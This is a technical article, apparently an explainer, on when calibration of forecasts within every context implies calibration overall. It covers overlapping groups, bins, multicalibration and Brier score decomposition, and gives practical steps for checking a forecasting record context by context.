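# Conditional and marginal calibration: when a forecaster calibrated in every context is calibrated overall

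## What it means to be calibrated overall and within each context

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Meteorologists developed the idea to judge their forecasts. Statisticians, insurers, doctors and machine-learning researchers now use it to ask whether people can take a stated probability literally.

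A forecaster's cases usually fall into groups, such as seasons, hospitals or types of question. Calibration can be judged over all the cases together or within each group separately.

### A record of 100 days

Suppose a forecaster gave the chance of rain on each of 100 days, 40 in winter and 60 in summer, always as either 20% or 60%.

| Season | Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
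|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Winter | 60% | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| Summer | 20% | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Summer | 60% | 15 | 9 | 60% |

Real records do not come out this exactly. To exclude chance variation, we treat the 100 days as the complete set of cases rather than a sample from a longer run.

The forecast p is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y is 1 if it rained and 0 if the day stayed dry. The average of Y over any set of days is therefore the fraction of those days with rain. The context Z is the variable that sorts the days into groups, which here is the season. In a hospital, Z might be the patient group or the ward. Each case has exactly one value of Z, and statisticians also call the groups strata.

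The expectation E[Y] is the average of Y over all the cases. Here 40 of the 100 days are rainy, so E[Y] is 0.40. A conditional expectation is the same average over only the cases that meet a condition, so E[Y | Z = winter] is 22/40 = 0.55 and E[Y | Z = summer] is 18/60 = 0.30. With no season specified, E[Y | Z] is a quantity that varies with the day, equal to 0.55 on every winter day and 0.30 on every summer day.

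Since E[Y | Z] varies, it has an average of its own. Winter makes up 40% of the days and summer 60%, so that average is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40, which is E[Y] again. By the law of total expectation, this always happens:

E[Y] = Σ P(Z = z) × E[Y | Z = z] = E[ E[Y | Z] ],

where the sum runs over the contexts z. In words, the average of a quantity equals the weighted average of its averages within groups, each group's weight being its share of the cases. Textbooks also call this the tower property. It assumes nothing about the weather or the forecaster's skill, because it only rearranges a sum. It does require the same set of cases on both sides of the equation.

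The law also holds within a subset if the weights come from that subset. Of the 40 winter days, one eighth had a forecast of 20% and seven eighths had a forecast of 60%, so the winter frequency is 1/8 × 0.20 + 7/8 × 0.60 = 0.55. The two forecasts were equally common over the whole year, so using the full-year weights for winter would give 0.40 instead of the correct 0.55. In symbols, E[Y | Z] = E[ E[Y | p, Z] | Z ].

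### Three properties, from weakest to strongest

**Average balance** requires that the average forecast equal the overall frequency of the event:

E[p] = E[Y].

In the record, the forecaster gave 20% on 50 days and 60% on the other 50, an average of 40%, and it rained on 40 of the 100 days. The average forecast matches the frequency of rain, but this is a weak property. A second forecaster who swapped the two values would also average 40%, even though it rained on only 10 of the 50 days with a forecast of 60% and on 30 of the 50 with a forecast of 20%.

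**Overall calibration** rules the swapped forecaster out. It requires that among all cases with a given forecast, the event happen in that fraction of them:

E[Y | p] = p.

To check overall calibration, we pool the seasons and group the days by forecast. At 20% there were 1 + 9 = 10 rainy days in 50, and at 60% there were 21 + 9 = 30 in 50, so the first forecaster is calibrated overall. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) plots the same comparison as a curve of observed proportion against forecast, which is the diagonal for a calibrated forecaster. Overall calibration implies average balance, since averaging both sides of E[Y | p] = p over all the cases gives E[Y] = E[p].

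*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a practical reason to want this property. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule directly to the forecast.

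**Calibration within contexts** is the same requirement in each context separately, at every forecast value:

E[Y | p, Z] = p.

Here we test each row of the table separately. The shares with rain are 20%, 60%, 20% and 60%, each equal to its forecast, so the first forecaster passes again. If a seasonal report shows only that the average winter forecast matched the winter frequency of rain, it establishes average balance within winter, not calibration within winter, because a forecaster could achieve that match with winter forecasts that were individually far off.

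The property depends on the choice of Z. The table doesn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated by wind direction or by day of the week. The choice matters because, as Gopalan and Hu describe, a disease predictor can be calibrated over a general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figures much. One response is to require calibration on many groups at once. *Multicalibration*, a term from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), is calibration on every set in a chosen family. Unlike seasons, these sets may overlap.

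In the extreme case, Z contains all the information available to the forecaster. Calibration within contexts then requires every forecast to equal the true average outcome for cases with exactly the same information. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, calls this strong calibration and considers it unattainable in practice because models are fitted to a finite number of noisy observations.

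### The names in use

The word "marginal" causes most of the confusion over names. In statistics it means averaged over some other variable, and authors differ about which one. Recent machine-learning work averages over the context and conditions on the forecast. For example, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) defines marginal calibration as the property E[Y | p] = p, as opposed to the same property on many groups.

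In forecast verification, the branch of statistics that grew up around weather forecasting, marginal calibration also averages over the forecasts themselves. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) considered forecasts that are whole distributions, such as distributions of wind speed. They called a forecaster marginally calibrated if, in the long run, the average of the forecast distributions matches the distribution of the outcomes, which they described as "the equality of forecast climate and actual climate". This is a substantial requirement for wind speed, because the two must agree at every speed. For a yes-or-no event, only one probability has to match, so the requirement reduces to E[p] = E[Y]. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, note that for such events this is strictly weaker than calibration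 at each forecast value. The forecaster with the swapped values is therefore marginally calibrated in the 2007 sense but badly miscalibrated in the machine-learning sense.

An author's field does not reliably indicate what they mean by "marginal calibration". Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write about machine-learning classifiers and use the term for average balance. Resin and colleagues also report a third use, in work on outcomes with several classes, where the term means that the probability of each class is calibrated when considered separately. With two classes, this is equivalent to overall calibration.

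From here on, "marginal calibration" means E[Y | p] = p, as it does in machine learning, and is usually called "overall calibration". The 2007 property, applied to yes-or-no events, is called "average balance".

"Conditional calibration" needs similar care. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use it for calibration given some feature of the forecast itself, such as its median. They exclude outside variables like season on principle, because they hold that forecasts should be judged only from the pairs of forecast and outcome. In what follows, the condition is always the context. Medical statisticians use different terms. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, define four levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Weak calibration requires average balance and also that risk estimates be, on the whole, neither too extreme nor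 too close to the average. Their "mean calibration" is average balance, but Gatti lists "mean-calibration" as a synonym for overall calibration, so readers need the formula to tell which meaning is intended.

| Property | Condition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance | E[p] = E[Y] | Global unbiasedness in Gatti; mean calibration or calibration-in-the-large in Van Calster and colleagues; marginal calibration in Gneiting and colleagues, for yes-or-no events |
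| Overall calibration | E[Y \| p] = p | Auto-calibration in Gatti and in Resin and colleagues; moderate calibration in Van Calster and colleagues; marginal calibration in much machine-learning work |
| Calibration within contexts | E[Y \| p, Z] = p | Conditional calibration; strong calibration if Z includes every predictor; multicalibration if the groups form a chosen collection and may overlap |

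### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster who said 40% on all 100 days would also be calibrated overall, because 40% is the only forecast value to check and it rained on 40% of the days. Dawid mentions this case in passing to explain why calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Gopalan and Hu point out that the constant forecast and the best possible forecast are both perfectly calibrated, so they cannot be distinguished by calibration alone.

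The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome Y, so lower is better. The next table gives the score for the forecasters so far and for one more, who knew only the season and forecast 55% on every winter day and 30% on every summer day.

| Forecasts | Average balance | Overall calibration | Calibration within seasons | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
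| 20% or 60%, as in the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.200 |
| The same values, swapped | Yes | No | No | 0.360 |
| Always 40% | Yes | Yes | No | 0.240 |
| 55% in winter, 30% in summer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.225 |

The seasonal forecaster is calibrated in both contexts but less accurate than the forecaster of the original record, who could tell wet days from dry ones within a season. So even forecasters with the strongest of the three properties can differ in accuracy. On a winter day from the second row of the record, the three forecasters who are calibrated overall would give 60%, 55% and 40%. These numbers don't contradict each other, as Gopalan and Hu remark of a similar case, because each is an average over a different set of days.

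Gneiting and colleagues call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and recommend as much of it as calibration allows. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity, the 90% intervals from the forecaster with full information contained 90.0% of the outcomes and had an average width of 3.29. The forecaster who always gave the long-run distribution had almost equally good coverage, at 90.7%, but with an average width of 4.65.

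A model can also rank cases well and be miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, NICE Framingham and QRISK2, on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham was very slightly better at separating patients who developed the disease from those who did not, but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

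Calibration is therefore a limited property, but it is the one that lets a person act on a stated probability without adjusting it. The evidence for it often comes separately for each context. A user of the rain forecasts might receive one report on winter and another on summer, each showing good calibration at 20% and at 60%, with no pooled figures in either. In the record above, the pooled figures also matched the forecasts, with rain on 10 of the 50 days given 20% and 30 of the 50 days given 60%. The user has to decide whether good calibration in every context guarantees good calibration overall.

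## Why calibration in every context gives calibration overall, and not the reverse

It does, provided that the contexts divide up the cases without overlapping and that we judge the same forecasts on the same cases both times. The proof takes one line:

E[Y | p] = E[ E[Y | p, Z] | p ] = E[p | p] = p.

The first equality is the law of total expectation, applied only to the cases with forecast p, so each context's weight is its share of those cases. The second equality uses the assumption that the forecaster is calibrated within contexts, which means the frequency is exactly p in each one. The third holds because p is constant among cases that all have that forecast.

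Counts make the same point. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on 200 days at the coast and 100 days inland.

| Region | Days with a 30% forecast | Rainy days | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Inland | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The weights here are 2/3 and 1/3, but any other weights would give the same answer, because a weighted average of equal numbers is that number.

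The argument is standard. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) use it in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* for classifiers that give a probability to each of several classes. If the probabilities are calibrated given the whole list of them, then each is also calibrated on its own. Gneiting and Resin prove similar implications for forecasts of whole distributions in one line, by taking expectations.

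The proof also works within a single context. If a forecaster is calibrated in every combination of region and season, we can apply the proof to the coastal days alone, with season as Z, and conclude that the forecaster is calibrated at the coast. Calibration on a fine division of the cases therefore gives calibration on any coarser division made by merging its parts.

### When calibration within contexts is only approximate

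Let e_z be the error in context z at forecast p, meaning the frequency of the event there minus p, and let w_z be that context's weight. Subtracting p from both sides of the law of total expectation gives

E[Y | p] − p = Σ w_z × e_z.

The overall error is the weighted average of the errors within contexts, with their signs. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the size of the overall error is at most the weighted average of their sizes:

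|E[Y | p] − p| ≤ Σ w_z × |e_z|.

Suppose it had rained on 64 of the 200 coastal days and 27 of the 100 inland days. The errors are then +2 and −3 percentage points, and their average size is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.3 points. The pooled frequency is 91/300, or 30.3%, so the overall error is only 0.3 points because the two errors partly cancel. If it had rained on 33 inland days instead of 27, both errors would be positive and could not cancel. The pooled frequency would be 97/300, and the overall error would equal the bound of 2.3 points. In both cases, the overall error is no larger than the worst error in either context.

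Gupta and Ramdas prove the same bound averaged over all forecast values. Their classifier picks one class for each case and reports its confidence in that choice. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error is never larger when computed without regard to which class the classifier picked than when computed separately for each class.

In *Fair Spatial Indexing*, Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023) prove a corresponding result for average balance. They divide a map into neighbourhoods that cover it without overlapping, take the gap in each between the average score and the frequency of the event, and average the gaps, weighting by population. This average is at least as large as the gap for the whole map, and dividing neighbourhoods further can never reduce it.

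Splitting a context into smaller ones can easily increase the average error within contexts. Suppose that of the original 60 rainy days in 200 at the coast, where the error was zero, 40 fell among 100 days in the north and 20 among 100 in the south. Splitting the coast into north and south then gives errors of +10 and −10 points, although no forecast or outcome has changed. Two forecasters' average errors within contexts are therefore comparable only if both are calculated over the same contexts.

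The worst error in any context also limits how much miscalibration can harm decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for selecting people from two groups so that the proportion who turn out positive is the same in each group, among those selected and among those rejected. The paper shows that if no score is off by more than ε in either group, each proportion differs between the groups by at most 2ε. This is because each proportion is an average of frequencies that lie within ε of their scores, and the two groups can err in opposite directions. In the paper's experiments, the differences were considerably smaller than 2ε.

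### Contexts must not overlap

Patient groups often overlap, since someone can be both diabetic and over 65. For example, 60 cases might have a forecast of 50%, with 20 of them in both group A and group B.

| Cases | Number | Events |
|---|---|---|
| In A only | 20 | 5 |
| In B only | 20 | 5 |
| In both | 20 | 15 |
| All | 60 | 25 |

Groups A and B each have 40 cases, 20 of which they share, and the event happened in 20 of each group's 40 cases. The forecaster, who gives 50% every time, is calibrated on each group but not overall, because the event happened in only 25 of the 60 distinct cases, or 42%. Adding the two groups' totals gives 40 events in 80 cases because it counts the shared cases twice, and the event happened in 15 of those 20.

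A group's excess is the number of events in it minus the number that the forecasts implied. The excess is zero in A, zero in B and 15 − 10 = 5 in the overlap. Adding the excesses of A and B counts the overlap twice, so the excess over all the cases is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, which matches the 25 events that happened where the forecasts implied 30. Since A and B are each calibrated, the forecasts are calibrated overall only if they are also calibrated in the overlap.

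*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the general rule. If each group is represented by a function equal to 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere, a forecaster who is calibrated on several groups is also calibrated on any weighted sum of their functions. When the groups cover all the cases without overlapping, their functions add up to 1 everywhere, which represents the whole population, so the forecaster is calibrated overall. The functions of the overlapping groups A and B add up to 2 on the overlap, so calibration on A and B alone does not guarantee calibration overall.

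The simplest remedy is to add the whole population to the list of groups. Noarov and Roth (2023) do this in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, where their informal definition requires calibration overall as well as on each group. The alternative is to sort the cases by whether they belong to A only, B only, or both. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* does this for forecasts made one after another, where the forecaster must know each case's memberships before forecasting.

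Sorting by membership can turn m groups into as many as 2^m cells, many of them nearly empty. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) measured the effect of this on a related guarantee, that a set of candidate answers should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Its simulation had three yes-or-no labels that could occur together, giving eight possible answers. With 100 training examples and independent labels, a method that treated each combination as its own cell used its most cautious setting in 47.8% of cells, while a method that kept the original overlapping groups did so in 0.1% of groups. The average set contained 6.30 of the eight answers with separate cells and 4.59 with overlapping groups.

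### Calibration must hold at each forecast value

Suppose the reports from the coast and inland show only that the average forecast in each region matched the frequency of rain there. The law of total expectation then gives only E[p] = E[Y], which means that the average forecast matched the frequency of rain overall. The following record is consistent with both reports.

| Region | Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Share with rain |
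|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 20% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Coast | 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Inland | 20% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Inland | 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

In each region, the average forecast was 40% and it rained on 40% of days. But across the two regions combined, it rained on 60 of the 150 days with a forecast of 20%, and on 60 of the 150 days with a forecast of 60%.

Forecasters can produce such records without trying to. Resin and colleagues consider a forecast that is a random sample from the long-run distribution of outcomes. In a place where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster might pick five past days at random and report the fraction that were rainy. These forecasts average 40%, matching the overall rate of rain, but they vary only by chance, so it rains on 40% of days whichever forecast the forecaster gives. Resin and colleagues note that many practical methods build forecasts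 from samples, including the sets of simulations that weather services run.

### The forecast, the cases and the bins must stay the same

Throughout the proof, p must mean the same number. It doesn't matter how the forecaster arrived at that number, so one model could supply the coastal forecasts and another the inland ones. But if someone tests one set of numbers for calibration and then uses another, the proof doesn't cover the second set.

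Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two forecasters who each say either 25% or 75%, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both say 25%, always happens when both say 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is calibrated. When the first says 25%, for instance, the event happens 25% of the time, which is the average of 0% and 50%. But the average of the two forecasts is not calibrated, because it is 25% only when both forecasters say 25%, and then the event never happens. A composite forecast, which combines forecasts for several possible contexts into one probability, is also a new forecast that needs its own justification.

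The contexts checked must also cover every case in the pooled record. On the coast and inland, it rained on 90 of the 300 days with a forecast of 30%, so the reports of calibration there were correct. But if the pooled record also contains 100 days in the mountains with the same forecast, and it rained on 50 of them, the total is 140 rainy days in 400, or 35%.

Many forecasters use a continuous scale, on which few cases share exactly the same forecast, so analysts group nearby forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. Calibration in every context then guarantees calibration overall if the pooled test uses the same bins as the tests within contexts or merges them, but not if it divides them more finely. Suppose that half the days in each of two regions had a forecast of 20% and half 40%, and that it rained on 30% of the days with each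 forecast in each region. With a single bin from 20% to 40%, the forecasts are calibrated in both regions and overall, because they average 30%. A pooled test with a separate bin for each forecast would show that both were off by 10 points, since it rained on 45 of the 150 days with each forecast.

### The guarantee is specific to averages

The proof works for probabilities because a frequency is an average, and pooling contexts averages their frequencies. It can fail for forecasts of other quantities, such as variance, which measures how much an outcome varies. Noarov and Roth repeat an example from earlier work by Jung and colleagues. Two types of case are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 in one and always 1 in the other. The variance within each type is 0, so a forecaster who always predicts a variance of 0 is right about both types. But the pooled outcomes are half zeros and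 half ones, so their variance is 0.25.

The proof requires that if two distributions have the same value of the forecast quantity, any mixture of them has that value too. Means and quantiles have this property. For example, if a tenth of days exceed 20 mm of rain at the coast and a tenth do so inland, a tenth do so overall. Noarov and Roth show that, under mild technical conditions, forecasts of a quantity can be multicalibrated if and only if the quantity has this property. Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure average loss in the worst cases, lacks it on its own, but forecasters can still achieve multicalibration for it by forecasting the corresponding quantile alongside it.

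### The origin of the contexts does not matter

In the proof, Z is only a label that sorts the cases. It need not be fixed in advance, known to the forecaster or independent of the forecast. In Gupta and Ramdas's inequality, Z is the class that the classifier picked, and the same proof works. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, take Z to be what competing forecasters predict. They call a forecaster cross-calibrated if calibration holds whatever the competitors predict, and observe that ordinary calibration is weaker because it only has to hold on average over those predictions.

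Z can even be a consequence of the forecast. Suppose a hospital forecasts a 30% risk of complications for each of 300 patients, and doctors use the forecasts to help decide which 200 go to one ward and which 100 go to another. If 60 patients on the first ward and 30 on the second have complications, then 90 of the 300 do, which is 30%, regardless of how the forecasts affected who went where. If the hospital later uses the forecasts differently and the complication rates change, the cases have a new distribution, and the old evidence of calibration may no longer apply.

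The choice of Z does affect how hard it is to be calibrated within contexts. At the extreme, someone could sort the days by whether it rained. The frequency of rain would then be 100% in one context and 0% in the other, so a forecast of 30% would match neither. The proof would still be valid, but a forecaster who said 30% would not meet its assumption of calibration in every context.

### Changing the mix of contexts does no harm

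The weights in the proof can take any values that add up to 1, so a forecaster who is calibrated in every context stays calibrated overall when some contexts become more common, as long as the event rate given the forecast and the context stays fixed. Suppose that next year the 30% forecasts fall on 50 coastal days and 250 inland days. If it still rains on 30% of such days in each region, it will rain on 15 + 75 = 90 of the 300 days, as before.

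When calibration is only approximate, the overall error depends on the mix of contexts. The errors of +2 points at the coast and −3 inland nearly cancelled, leaving an overall error of 0.3 points. With 50 coastal and 250 inland days, the same errors would give an overall error of (50 × 2 − 250 × 3)/300, or about −2.2 points. Whatever the mix, the size of the overall error can't exceed that of the largest error in any context, here 3 points.

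Some machine-learning researchers hope that calibration in several known settings will carry over to a new one. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) derives a bound under which a method that is well calibrated on every known domain is likely to do well on a new domain that resembles a mixture of them. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) proves that, in a linear setting with unlimited data, models calibrated on multiple domains do not rely on spurious correlations. It also reports that tuning models for calibration across domains significantly improved their performance on unseen ones. These results need extra assumptions because a new domain can have new event rates. The proof above needs no such assumptions when the new domain is only a different mix of the old contexts.

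### Why the converse fails

Overall calibration does not imply calibration within contexts. Suppose it rained on 80 of the 200 coastal days with a 30% forecast and on 10 of the 100 inland days with the same forecast. The total is again 90 in 300, so the forecaster is calibrated overall, but the forecast was 10 points too low at the coast and 20 points too high inland. If the mix changed to 50 coastal and 250 inland days, the same rates of rain would give 20 + 25 = 45 rainy days, or 15%, and the forecaster would no longer be calibrated overall.

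Gupta and Ramdas describe a patient who is told, with 60% confidence, that they have a certain disease. In their example, the diagnosis is right for 20% of patients told they have one disease and for 100% of those told they have another. The two groups are the same size, so the diagnosis is right for 60% of patients overall and the classifier appears perfectly calibrated. But the patient wants to know how often the diagnosis is right among people given the same diagnosis with the same confidence.

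They found a milder version of this in a real image classifier, ResNet-50, tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Among images classified with 50% to 60% confidence, the average confidence was 54.5% and the overall accuracy was almost exactly the same. Yet the classifier was right only about 20% of the time when it chose one class and about 90% when it chose another. Across four types of network, the calibration error computed class by class was often two to three times the error computed without regard to class.

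Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues give an example in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*. Dry and rainy days alternate, and a forecaster says 50% every day. This forecaster is calibrated overall, since it rains on half the days. But if the context is whether the day's number is odd or even, it always rains in one context and never in the other, so the forecaster is calibrated in neither.

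In each example the context holds information about the event that the forecast lacks. This is the only thing that separates the two kinds of calibration. Calibration within contexts is equivalent to overall calibration together with

E[Y | p, Z] = E[Y | p],

which means that once we know the forecast, learning the context does not change the probability of the event. If both conditions hold, then E[Y | p, Z] = E[Y | p] = p. In the other direction, calibration within contexts gives overall calibration by the proof above, so both sides of the extra condition equal p. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, make the same division for predictions about people in different groups, where the extra condition goes by the name of sufficiency.

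Sufficiency alone is not enough either. If it rained on 100 of the 200 coastal days and 50 of the 100 inland days, the region would add nothing to the forecast, but the forecast of 30% would be wrong in both regions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* points out that relabelling the scores fixes this, here by replacing 30% with 50%.

The forecast need not reveal the context. In the first table of this section, a 30% forecast could be for the coast or inland. The forecaster only had to take account of what the region implied about rain, so that rain was equally likely in both places after a 30% forecast.

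How demanding this is depends on Z. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes choices of Z that range from no context to every input to the model, and the last of these gives the strong calibration mentioned earlier. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) goes further and allows any group, even one made up only of the people for whom the predictor was wrong, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group.

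### Measuring what the forecast leaves out

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado put a number on the missing information by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Let C = E[Y | p] be the frequency of the event given the forecast, and Q = E[Y | p, Z] its frequency given both the forecast and the context. Then

E[(p − Y)²] = E[(p − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term on the right is overall miscalibration. The second is the information loss, which is zero only if the context adds nothing to the forecast. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows both the forecast and the context. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado mainly take Q to be the frequency given all the features available to the model, but their result also applies when Q is the frequency given the forecast and a single context.

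In their own example, two types of case are equally common. The event happens in 90% of one type and 10% of the other, and the forecaster always says ½. The forecaster is calibrated overall, because the event happens half the time. The information loss is ½ × (0.5 − 0.9)² + ½ × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. The next table compares this with earlier examples, including the forecaster from the 100-day record who said 40% every day.

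| Forecast and context | Miscalibration | Information loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ½; event rates of 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Always ½; alternating wet and dry days | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 40%; rain on 55% of winter and 30% of summer days | 0 | 0.015 | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| 30%; rain on 40% of coastal and 10% of inland days | 0 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
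| 30%; rain on 30% of days in both regions | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The last two rows have the same Brier score and the same overall calibration, but a forecaster who took account of the region could lower the score in only one of them, from 0.21 to 0.19.

The first two terms of the split add up to E[(p − Q)²], the average squared error within contexts. If this sum is zero, both terms must be zero, which again gives overall calibration. If only the miscalibration is zero, the information loss can still be large, as in the first two rows.

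The split also shows which mistakes a forecaster can correct by adjusting the numbers alone. Replacing every 30% with another value changes the coastal and inland forecasts together, so it cannot correct both when one is too low and the other too high. In simulations by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, adjusting the scores of three models brought miscalibration close to zero but left the information loss essentially unchanged. The information loss was much smaller for a model given two variables instead of one, and rounding the scores to a few values increased it.

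## How to check a forecasting record context by context

The guarantee of overall calibration assumes that the forecaster is calibrated in every context. A real record can support that assumption but can't prove that it holds exactly. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days could easily see rain on 25 or 35 of them. Anyone checking the record has to distinguish such luck from real error, which gets harder as the cases are divided into smaller groups.

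### The steps in order

1. Fix the contexts before looking at the outcomes, and define them by facts available before each outcome. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, apply this rule to any subset of forecasts, because a forecaster does not know the outcome when issuing the forecast.
2. Fix the forecast bins, and use the same ones in every context so that the counts will add up later. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the trade-off for a related kind of chart. Very few bins can hide miscalibration, while many bins can make even perfectly calibrated forecasts look uneven in a small sample.
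3. Decide what counts as one case. Then, for each cell (a combination of one context and one bin), count the cases and the events and average the forecasts.
4. Subtract the average forecast from the frequency of the event to get the cell's error, and calculate how large an error chance alone would typically produce.
5. Pool the contexts by adding up their counts. Averaging their percentages would give a context with 20 cases the same weight as one with 400.

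The fourth step usually uses the standard error, which for n independent cases with forecast p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors between the forecast and the observed frequency about 5% of the time. The next table applies the steps to invented figures for a hospital that forecast the risk of readmission for 1,200 patients.

| Age | Forecast bin | Patients | Average forecast | Readmitted | Frequency | Error (points) | Standard error (points) |
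|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 0–20% | 500 | 10% | 55 | 11% | +1 | 1.3 |
| Under 65 | 20–40% | 400 | 30% | 100 | 25% | −5 | 2.3 |
| 65 and over | 0–20% | 100 | 10% | 9 | 9% | −1 | 3.0 |
| 65 and over | 20–40% | 200 | 30% | 80 | 40% | +10 | 3.2 |
| All | 0–20% | 600 | 10% | 64 | 10.7% | +0.7 | 1.2 |
| All | 20–40% | 600 | 30% | 180 | 30% | 0 | 1.9 |

In the upper bin, the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts were too high by 2.2 standard errors for younger patients and too low by 3.1 standard errors for older patients.

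Adding the counts also checks the records for errors. If the hospital had separately compiled a pooled record with 190 readmissions among 600 patients in that bin, one of the two records would be wrong. The law of total expectation cannot fail here, so the likely explanations are missing patients, patients counted twice or bins that do not match.

### What it costs to split the record

If a forecaster says 30% in 400 cases, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If those cases are split equally among 20 contexts, each context has only 20 cases and a standard error of about 10 points. The forecast in a context would then have to be wrong by about 20 points before an analyst could distinguish the error from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point error in one context, the analyst needs roughly 650 cases in that context.

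Having many cells creates a second problem. Ten contexts and 20 bins make 200 cells, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 10 of them even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the cells are independent, at least one false alarm is almost certain. With 20 cases forecast at 30% in every such cell, it is more likely than not that the observed frequency in some cell will differ from the forecast by 30 percentage points or more. An analyst who picks out that cell and then invents a reason for it has chosen the context by its outcomes.

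One remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing each of 200 cells at the 0.025% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but a cell then fails only if its error reaches about 3.7 standard errors. That is 8.4 percentage points with 400 cases and about 38 with 20, so small contexts could be badly miscalibrated and still pass.

Another remedy is to test all the cells together. An analyst can divide each error by its standard error and sum the squares of the results. For a calibrated forecaster with 200 independent, reasonably large cells, the total averages 200 and exceeds about 234 only 5% of the time. This test can detect many moderate errors that would not stand out individually, but it does not show which cells contain them. To find those cells, the analyst can search one half of the record for suspicious contexts and test only those on the other half.

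Small cells also distort comparisons between contexts. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 30%, chance alone makes the observed frequency differ from 30% by an average of about 8 percentage points with 20 cases, and about 2 with 400. A small patient group will therefore seem to get worse forecasts than a large one even when the forecasts are equally good. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, avoid this by comparing measures that unequal group sizes do not bias. One is the difference between the groups' average signed errors. However, a signed average over all forecasts measures only whether they are too high or too low on average.

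### Correlated cases

All these figures assume independent cases, so they are too optimistic for most real collections of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of failure to each of 400 companies, in 20 industries of 20 companies each. A slump in one industry could decide many of its questions at once. If outcomes within an industry have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 2.2, from 2.3 to 5.0 points. That is the standard error 83 independent cases would give.

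The effect can be far larger. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied prices in prediction markets, where thousands of trades may concern the same event. Standard errors that allowed for this were about 50 times as large as those that treated every trade as independent. We would expect an increase of that size if there were 2,500 times fewer independent cases.

Le also resampled the data to see how much the estimates varied. Resampling individual trades gave a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.75 for one estimated difference between large and small political trades. Resampling whole events gave a much wider interval, 0.12 to 1.80, which still excluded zero.

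Resampling whole events is a sensible default whenever one piece of news could settle several questions. Correlation between questions can occasionally reduce the error in a cell, however. If two candidates compete for one seat, a win for one means a loss for the other, so the errors on the two questions partly offset each other when both fall in the same cell.

The problem arises mainly when many questions are open at once. A forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast can take it into account, so the errors behave much more like independent ones. Dawid proved a general result about which tests a forecaster should expect to pass in this sequential setting.

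### Which selections make a fair test

Dawid considers a forecaster who each day gives a probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from one set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability. Someone else picks the days to test. They can use any rule, as long as they can decide whether to include a day by the day before, using only information the forecaster also has. Dawid calls such a selection admissible.

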